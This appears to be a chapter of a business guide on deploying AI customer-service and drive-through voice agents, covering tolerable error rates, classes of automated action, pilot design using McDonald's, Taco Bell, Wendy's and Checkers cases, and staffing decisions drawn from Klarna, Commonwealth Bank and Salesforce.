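Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Lost in Simulation*, that an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Simulated customers can also reveal information too early, invent facts or end the conversation too soon, which gives the agent a different task from the one the tester intended (*UserProxyBench*, 2026).

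Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions of an agent quickly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If this changes how the versions rank, the company should trust the results from people.

### How many errors a company can afford

Suppose automation saves a company $3 per conversation before it counts the cost of errors. The company breaks even when

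tolerable rate of extra errors = saving per conversation / average loss per error

Extra errors are those the system makes beyond what employees would make. The last column below shows how accurate the system would have to be at each step of a ten-step task if employees made no errors and the system's errors were independent.

| Average loss per error | Example | Tolerable rate of extra errors | Accuracy needed per step |
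|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Wrong item sent | 15% | 98.4% |
| $300 | Wrong flight cancelled | 1% | 99.9% |
| $3,000 | Money sent to the wrong account | 0.1% | 99.99% |

At these break-even rates, extra errors use up the whole saving. To keep $2 of the $3, the company could allow only a third as many extra errors, or 5%, 0.33% and 0.03%. The 5.3% failure rate of the best voice agent in the arena could be tolerable for $20 mistakes. For $300 mistakes it would be too high, at about five times the break-even rate, unless employees failed almost as often.

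The average loss is hard to estimate because a few errors can account for most of it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. If 99 errors in 100 cost $20 and the other costs $30,000, the average is about $320, and the tolerable error rate falls from 15% to 0.9%. A company that reviews its first 50 errors has a 61% chance of seeing only the $20 kind, so it should also work out the worst outcome each tool could cause, even if it hasn't happened yet.

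The formula counts only the company's losses. A customer who misses a funeral because an agent cancelled the wrong flight loses more than the fare, and the company should include that harm even if it would never have to pay for it.

### Four classes of action

A company can use these thresholds to decide what the system may do alone. The company should classify each action separately, because the system may report a delivery date and issue a refund in the same conversation.

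| Class | Examples | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | Opening hours, delivery status | A wrong answer costs little |
| Act and allow reversal | New delivery address before dispatch, appointment booking | The company can undo a mistake cheaply |
| Act after confirmation | Cancelling a booking, paying for a flight change | The customer can recognise a mistake and has a reason to stop it |
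| Require a person's approval | Large refund, transfer to a new account | A mistake is expensive and the customer can't or won't stop it |

An answer doesn't always belong in the first class. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer about refund rules, so a company should restrict answers that customers may rely on when spending money.

Being able to reverse an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. The system should save the old record and immediately tell the customer what it changed and how to undo it. Suppose an error costs $300 if nobody catches it, but $10 if the customer reports it the same day. If customers catch 80% of errors, the average loss per error falls to $68, and the tolerable error rate rises from 1% to 4.4%. The benefit would be much smaller if the notice were sent in an email that customers rarely open.

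For the third class, the system should show or read out the exact action, including the amount, and wait for a clear yes. Customers don't always check. One simulated customer in the study by Yao and colleagues accepted the wrong lamp without looking at its features. Customers also can't object to a rule they don't know about, so the shop with the limit on exchanges should have its agent say, "You can only exchange items from this order once. Is this everything?" Over the phone, background noise can drown out the yes, so a text message with a button may work better.

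Asking customers to confirm an action gives a company little protection against mistakes in their favour, since few people will turn down a refund that is too large. A person should approve refunds above a certain amount. The company also needs a total limit per customer, or someone could split one large refund into several small ones.

Approval takes time and reviewers miss errors. Suppose the system saves $3 per transfer but makes a $3,000 error in 1% of transfers. If review were free, a reviewer would have to catch 90% of these errors to reduce the rate to a tolerable 0.1%. If each review costs $1, the saving falls to $2 and the tolerable rate to 0.07%, so the reviewer would have to catch more than 93%. When 99 requests in 100 are correct, reviewers can easily start approving them without looking. A company can check for this by adding a few requests that it knows are wrong and stopping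 them before they take effect.

As with discounts, the company should enforce these classes in ordinary code, not through instructions to the model. A cancellation tool can block the action until it has a recorded confirmation for that booking. If the agent then changes the flight or the price, the tool should require a new confirmation.

### Whether software has to be better than people

Employees make mistakes too, and it would be inconsistent to accept their error rate but reject the same rate from software. Even at restaurant counters, mystery shoppers received the right order 92.7% of the time. A company that waits for near-perfect software may keep a service that makes more mistakes than the software it turned down. When nobody is on duty at night, software that is slightly worse than people can still help customers with actions that are easy to reverse.

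There are also good reasons to require more reliability from software than from employees. If one of ten employees misunderstands the refund rules, about a tenth of customers are affected, and a colleague may notice. An AI agent can apply the same misunderstanding to every customer. Suppose employees issue ten wrong refunds a day, while an agent issues none for 99 days and then 1,000 in one day after a faulty update. The daily average is the same, but the company has to find and correct all 1,000 at once. A daily limit on refunds would reduce the damage.

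Error rates also don't measure how serious the errors are. If employees make mistakes in 5% of conversations at an average cost of $20, their mistakes cost $1 per conversation. If software makes mistakes in 3% of conversations at an average cost of $60, its mistakes cost $1.80 per conversation. A fair comparison uses the same requests for both, because employees' error rates may rise once the software handles the easy ones.

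For actions that are cheap to reverse, software can act alone once its average loss is no higher than people's. For other actions, a company should require software to do better than people, partly because its tests may have missed a rare and expensive failure. It should also set a separate limit on the worst outcome. Rabanser and colleagues point to US aviation, which aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A refund tool doesn't need to be nearly that reliable, but the company still has to decide how much money a single fault could lose before a safeguard stops it.

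### Whether failures of older systems still matter

Error rates from 2024 are a poor guide to the models a company would buy in late 2026, so GPT-4o's airline score on τ-bench isn't a good reason to reject AI agents. The best score on the benchmark's retail tasks was 61% in 2024, and leading models now do much better. Barres, one of the creators of τ-Voice, reported in May 2026 that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't reason before they reply.

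A new product can contain an old model, as Deepgram's voice system did. In July 2026, the standard systems from ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Inworld also used an older language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, according to Artificial Analysis. A buyer should ask which model the product uses and whether the supplier can change it without notice.

Many old failures also had causes that a better model wouldn't remove, such as a system that couldn't see orders placed through a restaurant's app. Companies tend to give better models harder work. If an agent completes 80% of simple retail tasks, a company may move it to work like Sierra's banking tasks, which even the best models fail about half the time.

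Old failures are most useful as test cases. A company can test how the version it plans to buy handles a request to exchange two items when the shop allows only one exchange, or a booking cancellation when the customer's yes is unclear. It should run each test at least eight times, since an agent that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run.

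## Running a pilot and deciding to expand, pause or withdraw

A pilot is a trial with paying customers at a limited number of sites. A company needs one because test cases can't show how a system will cope with a wet Friday evening, a new cook and 15 waiting cars. The experience of four US fast-food chains shows how much depends on what a company decides before its pilot starts.

### McDonald's and IBM

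McDonald's bought Apprente, a start-up that made voice-ordering software, in 2019. By June 2021, it was testing the software at ten restaurants in Chicago. Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, said the system got about 85% of orders right and needed staff to help with about a fifth of them.

IBM took over the technology in October 2021, and the test grew to about 100 restaurants. According to Nation's Restaurant News, McDonald's wanted accuracy of at least 95% before adopting the system more widely. In 2022, the investment bank BTIG reported accuracy in the low 80% range.

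The 85% came from the company and the lower figure from an outside analyst, so the two don't show that accuracy fell as the test grew. They don't show progress towards 95% either. To get from 82% to 95%, the system would have had to eliminate almost three-quarters of its wrong orders.

It also isn't clear what the 95% target measured. Nation's Restaurant News calls it "order accuracy", which could mean the accuracy of what the software entered or of what the customer received. If McDonald's meant what the customer received, even perfect software would have missed the target in a kitchen that packed 94% of orders correctly.

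In June 2024, McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end its test of IBM's voice-ordering system, but said the work had made it confident that voice ordering would be part of its future. It planned to decide about a new system by the end of the year. IBM replied that its technology was "fast and accurate in some of the most demanding conditions" and that several other chains were discussing or piloting it.

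### McDonald's tries again

In 2026, McDonald's was testing a Google-powered system called ArchIQ at five US restaurants, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). A franchise owner wrote on X that the system had completed 90% of orders "without human escalations". In September 2026, the company said that Archy, the system's voice assistant, was more than 90% accurate, a figure that PYMNTS describes as self-reported and unaudited.

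The share of orders a system completes without help is different from its accuracy, even when the two figures are similar. If the system completes 90% of orders without help and gets 90% of those right, it handles only 81% of all orders correctly by itself. An accuracy just above 90% would also fall short of the 95% that McDonald's wanted from IBM, if both figures measure the same thing.

McDonald's has announced that the US rollout will start in 2027, although Sataua described the system as still in testing in October 2026. Announcing a rollout before a test ends makes it harder to act on a bad result. The company has committed about $8.5 billion to restaurant modernization, technology and operations through 2036, including $5 billion by 2030, according to QSR Web's *McDonald's commits $8.5B to restaurant modernization* (2026). ArchIQ is only part of that plan, but its performance matters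 a great deal because drive-throughs bring in 70% of the chain's US sales, as PYMNTS reports.

McDonald's expects the voice assistant to free at least 50 hours of work per restaurant each week. At $18 an hour, that would be worth about $47,000 a year. This is nearly half of the $100,000 in annual cash flow that the company hopes each restaurant will gain from ArchIQ, supply-chain and marketing savings combined. But McDonald's also says employees will use the time to serve customers, in which case the restaurant will still pay their wages. The pilot should therefore record whether restaurants schedule fewer hours.

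### Taco Bell's pause and recovery

Taco Bell expanded faster. By July 2024, its owner, Yum! Brands, had tested voice AI for more than two years and had it in more than 100 restaurants in 13 states, according to Engadget's *Taco Bell will add voice AI ordering to hundreds of drive-thrus*. *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024) reported that Yum planned to reach "hundreds" by the end of the year.

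By August 2025, the system was in more than 500 restaurants and had taken two million orders, by the company's count. That is only about 4,000 orders per restaurant, or roughly two weeks of AI orders at a typical Bojangles. Many restaurants had probably had the system only briefly or used it for only part of the day.

That month, after complaints and pranks such as the order for 18,000 cups of water, Taco Bell publicly reconsidered where to use the system. Mathews, its technology chief, said that a person might do better at a very busy restaurant and that the company would advise restaurants when to use the software and when to watch it closely. Yet by July 2026, the chain had voice AI in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states.

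The public record doesn't explain the recovery, though a change of supplier is one possibility. Restaurant Dive reports that Yum and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in March 2025 to build a system, which was then installed in about 500 restaurants. The 890 restaurants use software from a different company, Omilia. But Omilia has worked with Taco Bell since 2023, so some of its systems may already have been taking orders during the troubled summer. Taco Bell told Restaurant Dive that it still works with several suppliers, including Nvidia.

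The software may also have improved. Omilia says its system keeps track of each restaurant's stock and handles slang, humor and mid-order changes, which would address several of the old complaints. Omilia doesn't say in its announcement when it added these abilities. Or restaurants may have stopped using the software at the times it did worst. A chain that wanted to copy Taco Bell's recovery wouldn't know which of these changes to make.

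Omilia's published results are also hard to interpret. It says restaurants with the system have higher customer satisfaction and employee retention than those without, and that complaints and speed are "on par" or better, but it gives no accuracy figure. Mathews said the platform had proved itself in "select" restaurants, which may not be comparable with the rest.

### Wendy's and Checkers & Rally's

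In 2023, Wendy's began testing a system built with Google. By October 2024, it was in 36 company-operated restaurants in Ohio and Florida, according to Fortune (2024). In the first test, in Columbus, service was 22 seconds faster than the regional average. But if service there had already been 15 seconds faster before the test, the software could account for only seven of the 22 seconds.

Wendy's is still expanding its use of voice AI, according to *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering* (Betz, 2026). The expansion doesn't show how well the newer restaurants are doing.

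Checkers & Rally's tried Presto at company-owned restaurants and Valyant AI at franchised ones, according to Restaurant Dive. Presto was reselling Hi Auto's software at Checkers, and Hi Auto also supplied the chain's later, larger rollout.

The chain added Spanish to Hi Auto's system, by then in more than 350 of its restaurants, after a two-month test at five of them. A representative told QSR Web that the chain was pleased with the accuracy and the customers' reaction. The chain had also adjusted how the system offered extras, which shows that a pilot may need to change the sales script as well as the speech recognition.

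Checkers & Rally's now plans to have voice AI in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. PYMNTS reports that the system has taken more than 11 million orders in 2026. The planned number of restaurants is barely higher than when the system began taking orders in Spanish, so the main change is that staff help with half as many orders as in January.

The value of halving the intervention rate depends on the starting rate. With 1.1 million orders a month, a drop from 20% to 10% would spare employees 110,000 interventions a month, while a drop from 4% to 2% would spare them 22,000. The chain would also need to show that accuracy did not fall.

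### What the reversals and expansions prove

McDonald's withdrawal is good evidence that the IBM system wasn't ready for a national rollout, but it doesn't do much to show that software can't take drive-through orders. A system that gets 83% of orders right misses a 95% target, but a later one may meet it, and a product that disappoints one chain may suit another with a shorter menu. Taco Bell's pause is even weaker evidence against the technology, since the chain kept using voice AI.

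The later expansions are strong evidence that the technology is fit for the job. Checkers & Rally's has worked with Hi Auto since 2022 and can see its own refunds, complaints and labor costs, so it probably wouldn't have kept the system for years if it did obvious damage. Bojangles, another Hi Auto customer, plans to add 100 restaurants by mid-2027, according to QSR Web.

But expansion doesn't prove that customers get the right food. A chain might accept slightly more wrong orders in return for lower labor costs, or keep expanding because executives have promised investors a rollout. Nearly all the favorable figures come from the chains and their suppliers, and Presto's advertised 95% shows how misleading such figures can be. Mystery shoppers provide an outside check, but they have made too few visits to show whether AI or ordinary drive-throughs are more accurate.

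The evidence supports using voice ordering at some restaurants, but it does not show that voice ordering takes orders better than people do. A chain considering it still needs to run its own pilot.

### Write the criteria first

McDonald's was right to set a target before expanding. A complete set of criteria would also specify how to measure each result, when to decide and who decides. Here is an invented example for a 12-week pilot at 30 restaurants.

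| Measure | Expand | Extend the pilot once | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-taking accuracy, chain-wide estimate | At least 95% | 90% to 95% | Below 90% |
| Order-taking accuracy, worst restaurant | At least 90% | 80% to 90% | Below 80% |
| Orders needing staff help | 10% or less | 10% to 25% | Over 25% |
| Change in time per car, relative to comparison sites | No slower | Up to 10 seconds slower | Over 10 seconds slower |

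The chain expands only if all four results are in the "Expand" column, and it stops if any result is in the last column. Otherwise, it gets one more 12-week period to fix the problems. Without a limit on extensions, a pilot can go on for years because the next software version always looks promising.

Choosing the measures in advance also stops managers from picking a flattering one afterwards. If a useless system has a 5% chance of looking good on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of looking good on at least one.

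The thresholds should reflect how well employees do the same job. Before the pilot, the chain should record a few hundred orders taken by employees in each group of restaurants and score them by the rules it will use for the AI.

### Include the hardest sites

A small pilot can easily miss a problem that affects only some restaurants. Suppose one restaurant in ten has a speaker so close to a main road that traffic noise interferes with the software. A random sample of ten restaurants has a 35% chance of including none of these, and a sample of five has a 59% chance. Ten restaurants in one city are an even worse sample because they have similar weather and local accents.

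The chain should rank its restaurants by difficulty, based on traffic noise, languages spoken, menu complexity and length of the evening queue. It could then choose half the pilot restaurants from the hardest fifth. It can run the software at an easy site for the first week or two while engineers fix wiring and menu errors, but those results shouldn't count towards the decision.

Because the pilot contains too many hard sites, its plain average will make the system look worse than it would be across the chain. If accuracy is 85% at the 15 hard restaurants and 95% at the other 15, the pilot average is 90%. The hard group makes up only a fifth of the chain, so the better estimate is

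chain-wide accuracy = 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 95 = 93%

The chain should still report the 85%. It may decide to install the system at most restaurants and leave people in charge at the hard ones.

### Keep comparison sites

Speed, sales and staff turnover can change during a pilot for reasons unrelated to the software. To separate those changes from the software's effects, the chain can pair similar restaurants and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the system. The other keeps its usual order-takers until the pilot ends.

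Here are invented results for the average time per car.

| Restaurants | Before | During the pilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 330 seconds | 310 seconds | 20 seconds faster |
| Comparison sites | 340 seconds | 328 seconds | 12 seconds faster |

If restaurants with the system became 20 seconds faster and comparison restaurants became 12 seconds faster without it, the better estimate of the system's effect is eight seconds. Perhaps a simpler menu helped both groups. Comparing the two groups only during the pilot would give 18 seconds, because the restaurants with the system were already 10 seconds faster before the pilot. Wendy's comparison with a regional average and Omilia's comparison of restaurants with and without its system both need this kind of correction.

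Some benefits, such as lower staff turnover, need a much larger test to measure. In August 2026, 3.5% of workers in accommodation and food services quit, according to US labor statistics cited by PYMNTS. At that monthly rate, 20 restaurants with 25 employees each would have about 210 resignations a year. If a chain compared them with 20 similar restaurants, a difference of up to about 40 resignations, or 19%, could easily be due to chance. A small pilot therefore can't show whether the system reduces turnover by a tenth. Taco Bell has enough restaurants to measure this if it compares those using the system with suitable restaurants that don't.

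### Expand in stages

A chain whose pilot succeeds might expand from 30 restaurants to 100, then 300, and then the rest. It should wait at each stage until the system has been through at least one menu change and one busy promotion.

Expanding in stages limits the damage from a fault that the pilot missed. Suppose a bad menu update spoils 2% of orders and takes a week to find, and each restaurant gets 2,000 orders a week. The fault would spoil 1,200 orders across 30 restaurants, but 20,000 across 500. For the same reason, each new version of the software should go to a few restaurants first, even after the rollout is complete.

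If the system saves each restaurant $500 a month, delaying it at 400 restaurants for three months also costs the chain $600,000 in lost savings. The delay is worthwhile only if the extra evidence could change the decision, so the chain should write down what it expects to learn from each stage.

Checkers & Rally's sensibly began by testing its conversational AI in Spanish at five restaurants. But going straight from five to about 350 would make it easy to miss a local problem. An intermediate stage at 50 restaurants with many Spanish-speaking customers would have been a stronger test.

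### Let local managers switch it off

The shift manager is often the first to know that a microphone has failed or that the kitchen has run out of chicken. The manager should be able to return all orders to an employee's headset with one button and without permission from head office. This only works if someone on every shift still knows how to take orders.

Switching the system off can distort the pilot's results, however. Suppose the system takes 700 of a restaurant's 1,000 orders with 95% accuracy, and the manager turns it off for the 300 busiest. If it would have got only 80% of those right, its accuracy across all orders would have been 90.5%. The chain should record when and why each manager turns the system off, and report its accuracy alongside the share of orders it handled.

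Head office should not reward managers for keeping the system on. A manager with a usage target may leave it running through a bad evening, and the log will show a success. To learn how the system handles rush hour, the chain can schedule a few test evenings with an extra employee listening in.

### Decide in advance what triggers a pause

A pause can apply to one restaurant, one feature or the whole expansion. Stopping new installations is usually much cheaper than switching off a system that works at existing sites. These invented rules show how to match the response to the problem.

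| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 21% of a restaurant's orders need staff help in one day | Switch the system off there and look for the cause |
| The system ignores a stated allergy | Send all orders that mention allergies to staff, at every restaurant |
| Accuracy at the newest restaurants is three points below the previous group | Stop adding restaurants |
| A prank video spreads online | Check whether the safeguards worked before deciding |

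The 21% threshold comes from the normal daily variation. If a restaurant usually needs staff help with 15% of its 300 daily orders, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 300) = 2.1 percentage points

If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above 15%, or about 21%, chance alone would trigger roughly one alarm a week across 100 restaurants. A threshold of two standard deviations, or 19%, would produce at least two false alarms a day, and managers would soon ignore them. Before acting on a three-point drop across the newest group, the chain should confirm it with enough orders.

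A rise in complaints from ordinary customers would be a much better reason to pause a pilot than a prank video in which the software passes a customer's absurd order to an employee. Such a video is no reason to pause, because it shows the safeguard working.

The rules should also cover how a pause ends. The team has to identify the cause, add the failed conversations to its test set and show that the corrected version passes. It can then switch the system back on at a few of the affected restaurants before restoring it everywhere.

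### What the four chains are known to have done

None of the four chains has published a full pilot plan. "Not known" in the table means that public sources don't show whether the chain took that step.

| Step | McDonald's with IBM | Taco Bell | Wendy's | Checkers & Rally's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria set first | 95% accuracy target | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Hard sites included | Not known | 13 states by mid-2024, difficulty not known | Not known | Not known |
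| Comparison sites | Not known | Yes, selection unclear | Regional average | Not known |
| Expansion in stages | 10 restaurants, then about 100 | Over 100, then 500, then 890 | Columbus, then 36, then more | For Spanish, 5 before the wider rollout |
| Local control | Not known | Advice on when to use it | Not known | Not known |
| Pause rule | Not known | Slowed after complaints and pranks, advance rule not known | Not known | Not known |

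McDonald's has the clearest record of holding a system to a target before a wider rollout, even though people remember its test as a failure. The system reportedly missed the target, and McDonald's kept it out of almost all its restaurants. The company may have been wrong to let the test run for two and a half years, although it could have learned things in that time that it hasn't published.

Taco Bell expanded in stages but still had public trouble at 500 restaurants. Either its earlier tests didn't reveal the problems, or the company knew about them and expanded anyway. McDonald's next rollout will be a useful comparison because its five-restaurant test in June 2026 was smaller than its Chicago test five years earlier.

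### When to withdraw

A company should withdraw a system when it does serious harm that safeguards can't prevent, or when it is improving too slowly to be worth the wait. If accuracy rises from 82% to 84% in six months and the target is 95%, the system would need another 33 months at the same pace. The company can compare the cost of those months with the cost of trying another supplier.

Before abandoning the idea, the company should replay its recorded orders through a rival product. If the current system gets 83% right and the rival gets 93%, changing supplier may be enough. If both fail on the same orders, the cause is more likely to be the microphones, the menu data or the choice of requests to automate. The contract should let the company keep its recordings and use them for this test, and should protect customers' personal data.

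The contract should let the company leave without a large penalty and require the supplier to help with the changeover. McDonald's could end the IBM test without disrupting most of its business because only about 100 restaurants had the system. If it had ended the system after a national rollout, every restaurant would have needed people ready to take orders again.

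## Deciding how many staff to keep

A company can't easily withdraw a failing system if it has let go of the people who used to do the work. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Salesforce all set out to do customer service with fewer people, and the results differed.

### Klarna's claims in 2024

In February 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that its AI assistant, powered by OpenAI and launched a month earlier, was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, according to the company's release, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* (FF News). Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often.

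Klarna's figure of 700 people is an estimate of work, and it depends on assumptions that the release leaves out. Handling the 2.3 million conversations one at a time, at 11 minutes each, would take about 2,500 people working full time for the month. The lower figure makes sense if each person handled three or four chats at once, or if customers spent much of the 11 minutes waiting. People were still handling the remaining third of chats, which came to more than a million a month.

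Klarna's customer service and operations costs were already falling before it launched its assistant in 2024. They fell 16% from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, then another 15% to $203 million in 2024, according to figures the newsletter Fintech Takes took from the company's share prospectus. The assistant may have helped costs keep falling in 2024.

### The return to hiring people

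In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year. He now wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Ivanova (2025) presented this as a reversal in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

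The hiring plan was narrower than the headlines suggested. Klarna was testing a group of recruits who could log in and work from home, "in an Uber-type of setup", and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it used through outside firms, so they would take over work from other people more than from the AI. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reported that the company was keeping its AI. In June, Siemiatkowski described human service as something for VIPs and said of the two policies, "Two things can be true at the same time" (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

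Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. Both accounts could be right. Suppose 80% of customers were satisfied before the launch. If satisfaction then rose to 85% among the two-thirds with simple questions and fell to 70% among the rest, the average would still be 80%. To see the drop, a company has to measure satisfaction separately for hard requests.

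By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose 19% from a year earlier in the third quarter, from $42 million to $50 million, but its revenue grew by 26%, so the increase doesn't disprove the saving. However, the $60 million depends on Klarna's estimate of what it would have spent without the assistant, which is hard for outsiders to check.

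### A reversal or an extra option?

Klarna reversed its hiring policy but kept using AI. The work it attributed to the assistant grew by about a fifth during 2025, the year it supposedly returned to human staff. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes an assistant that is available at all hours in more than 25 markets. Customers can ask for a person or a callback if the assistant can't resolve their problem, which is slightly more limited than offering a person whenever the customer wants one.

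Klarna has also kept shrinking. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, Banking Dive reported from the company's prospectus. By the end of 2025, headcount was down 49% from 2022, according to Klarna (2026). These figures don't show how many people answer Klarna's customers, because they include engineers and marketers and leave out workers at the outside service firms that Klarna still uses.

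In November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users a new assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant* (2026). Two weeks earlier, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still cited Klarna as a leading example of a company that regretted its automation. Klarna's case doesn't prove that AI can't do most simple service work, although the company did admit to problems with quality.

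### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank cut 45 customer service jobs and said that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represented the staff, said that calls were rising and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank had been offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). It withdrew the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong.

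The bank's own numbers should have raised doubts. If all 45 jobs were full-time, at 38 hours a week, they came to 1,710 paid hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Even if half of that time went on breaks, training and waiting for calls, each call would have had to last about 26 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings too, but 2,000 fewer ordinary calls wouldn't have been enough to justify cutting 45 jobs.

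Overtime was a better measure than the number of calls because it showed how much work was left for people to do. A company paying overtime in a department it plans to cut should find out why before making the cuts.

### Salesforce and the count of rehired workers

Salesforce, which sells AI agents for customer service, made a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that AI handled about half of its customer conversations. Not all of the reduction came from layoffs. Salesforce then explained that it had moved hundreds of these people into other work, such as sales, and had stopped filling vacancies for support engineers.

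An outsider can't tell from staff numbers alone whether Salesforce cut too far. They would also need to know how waiting times and repeat contacts changed for the customers who still needed a person. Salesforce had an unusual reason to cut quickly, because its own support desk is an advertisement for its product.

Surveys of rehiring need a careful definition. If rehiring meant only that a company had started hiring again after cutting jobs because of AI, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank would be in the same group, even though the bank restored all 45 jobs while Klarna's workforce kept falling. Gartner's figure for rehiring by 2027 is only a prediction. Ivanova discussed Klarna alongside an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, but the survey covers AI projects of every kind and isn't evidence about support staff.

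### Why 60% fewer calls is not 60% less work

Conversational AI usually takes the short calls first. Suppose a call centre gets 100 calls an hour, of which 60 take four minutes and 40 take ten. If the AI takes all the short ones, the share of the work it removes is

(60 × 4) / (60 × 4 + 40 × 10) = 240 / 640 = 37.5%

The average call that staff answer lengthens from 6.4 minutes to ten. A manager who cut the team by 60%, to match the drop in calls, would go from 15 people on duty to six. Six people can work 360 minutes an hour, but the remaining calls take 400, so the queue would grow all day.

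Even a cut of 37.5% would be too large, because people have to be free when a call arrives. Call centres often plan for this with a formula called Erlang C, which assumes that customers call at random times and don't hang up. It gives

chance of waiting longer than t = B × e^(−(n − w)t / d)

where B is the chance that everyone is busy when a call comes in, n is the number of people on duty, w is the hours of work that arrive each hour and d is the average length of a call. After automation, w is 400 / 60, or 6.67. With 11 people on duty, B is 9.2%, and the chance of waiting longer than three minutes is

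0.092 × e^(−(11 − 6.67) × 3 / 10) = 2.5%

A cut of 37.5% would leave nine people, and the chance would then be about 16%. Smaller teams need proportionally more slack because they have fewer people to answer when several calls come at once.

The AI will also fail on some of the short calls. If it passes 12 of the 60 to staff, and each takes five minutes because the employee has to catch up, staff have 460 minutes of work an hour instead of 400, and the AI has removed only 28% of the work. The table shows how many people the call centre needs for 95% of callers to reach someone within three minutes, the same standard as in Spain's law.

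| Situation | Calls to staff per hour | Work per hour | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 640 minutes | 15 |
| AI finishes all the short calls | 40 | 400 minutes | 11 |
| AI hands back a fifth of the short calls | 52 | 460 minutes | 12 |
| The same, on a morning with 50% more calls | 78 | 690 minutes | 16 |
| AI outage at an ordinary time | 100 | 640 minutes | 15 |
| AI outage on the busy morning | 150 | 960 minutes | 20 |

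In ordinary hours, the AI takes 60% of the calls, but the company can do without only three of its 15 people, or 20%. That is still a useful saving, and it grows if the AI can also handle some of the long calls. A business case based on a 60% cut in staff would overstate the saving by a factor of three.

### Peaks and outages

With 12 people on duty on the busy morning, most callers would soon be waiting more than three minutes. The example also assumes the mix of calls stays the same, which is optimistic. When a storm grounds an airline's flights, the extra callers want to be rebooked or refunded, and few of those calls can be handled in four minutes.

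Outages cause a different kind of peak, because staff must also take the easy calls that the bot normally handles. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells phone and internet services to businesses and used the outage to argue for keeping human staff to answer calls. Companies can buy access to the same models separately from the public chatbots, so a chatbot outage doesn't always interrupt that access. A buyer should ask its supplier which services the system depends on.

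If a three-hour outage hit the call centre on its busy morning, the calls arriving each hour would need 960 minutes of work, and 12 people could do only 720. By the end, about 110 callers would be waiting if none had given up. A contract with a second AI company would help in many outages, but it might not have helped on September 3, when three of the best-known services failed.

### What happens to the people who stay

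Staff who get only the hard calls have a harder job, even if they spend less time talking. Before automation, each person in the example answered about 21 ten-minute calls in an eight-hour shift, and the 32 short calls in between gave them a rest. After automation, with 12 people on duty, each answers about 27 ten-minute calls and few short ones. If the long calls also come from angry customers, the company can expect more people to quit, so it should plan longer breaks between calls.

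Targets have to change as well. Each person answers 4.3 calls an hour, down from 6.7, so a manager who kept the old target would punish people for the software's success. Staff could meet it only by rushing the customers who most need help.

New employees also learned the job on the short calls. Someone who used to spend the first month on delivery dates and passwords may now start with a disputed payment. And when experienced people leave, they take knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which department can fix a stuck refund. Leggett criticized Klarna for this, saying it had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge. Hiring the same number of new people a year later wouldn't bring that knowledge back.

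### AI that advises staff

A company can instead keep people answering customers and give them an AI assistant. The best evidence on this approach comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company. The company's AI tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages in 2020 and 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it.

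Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained most. Those with two months' experience did as well with the tool as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled and experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

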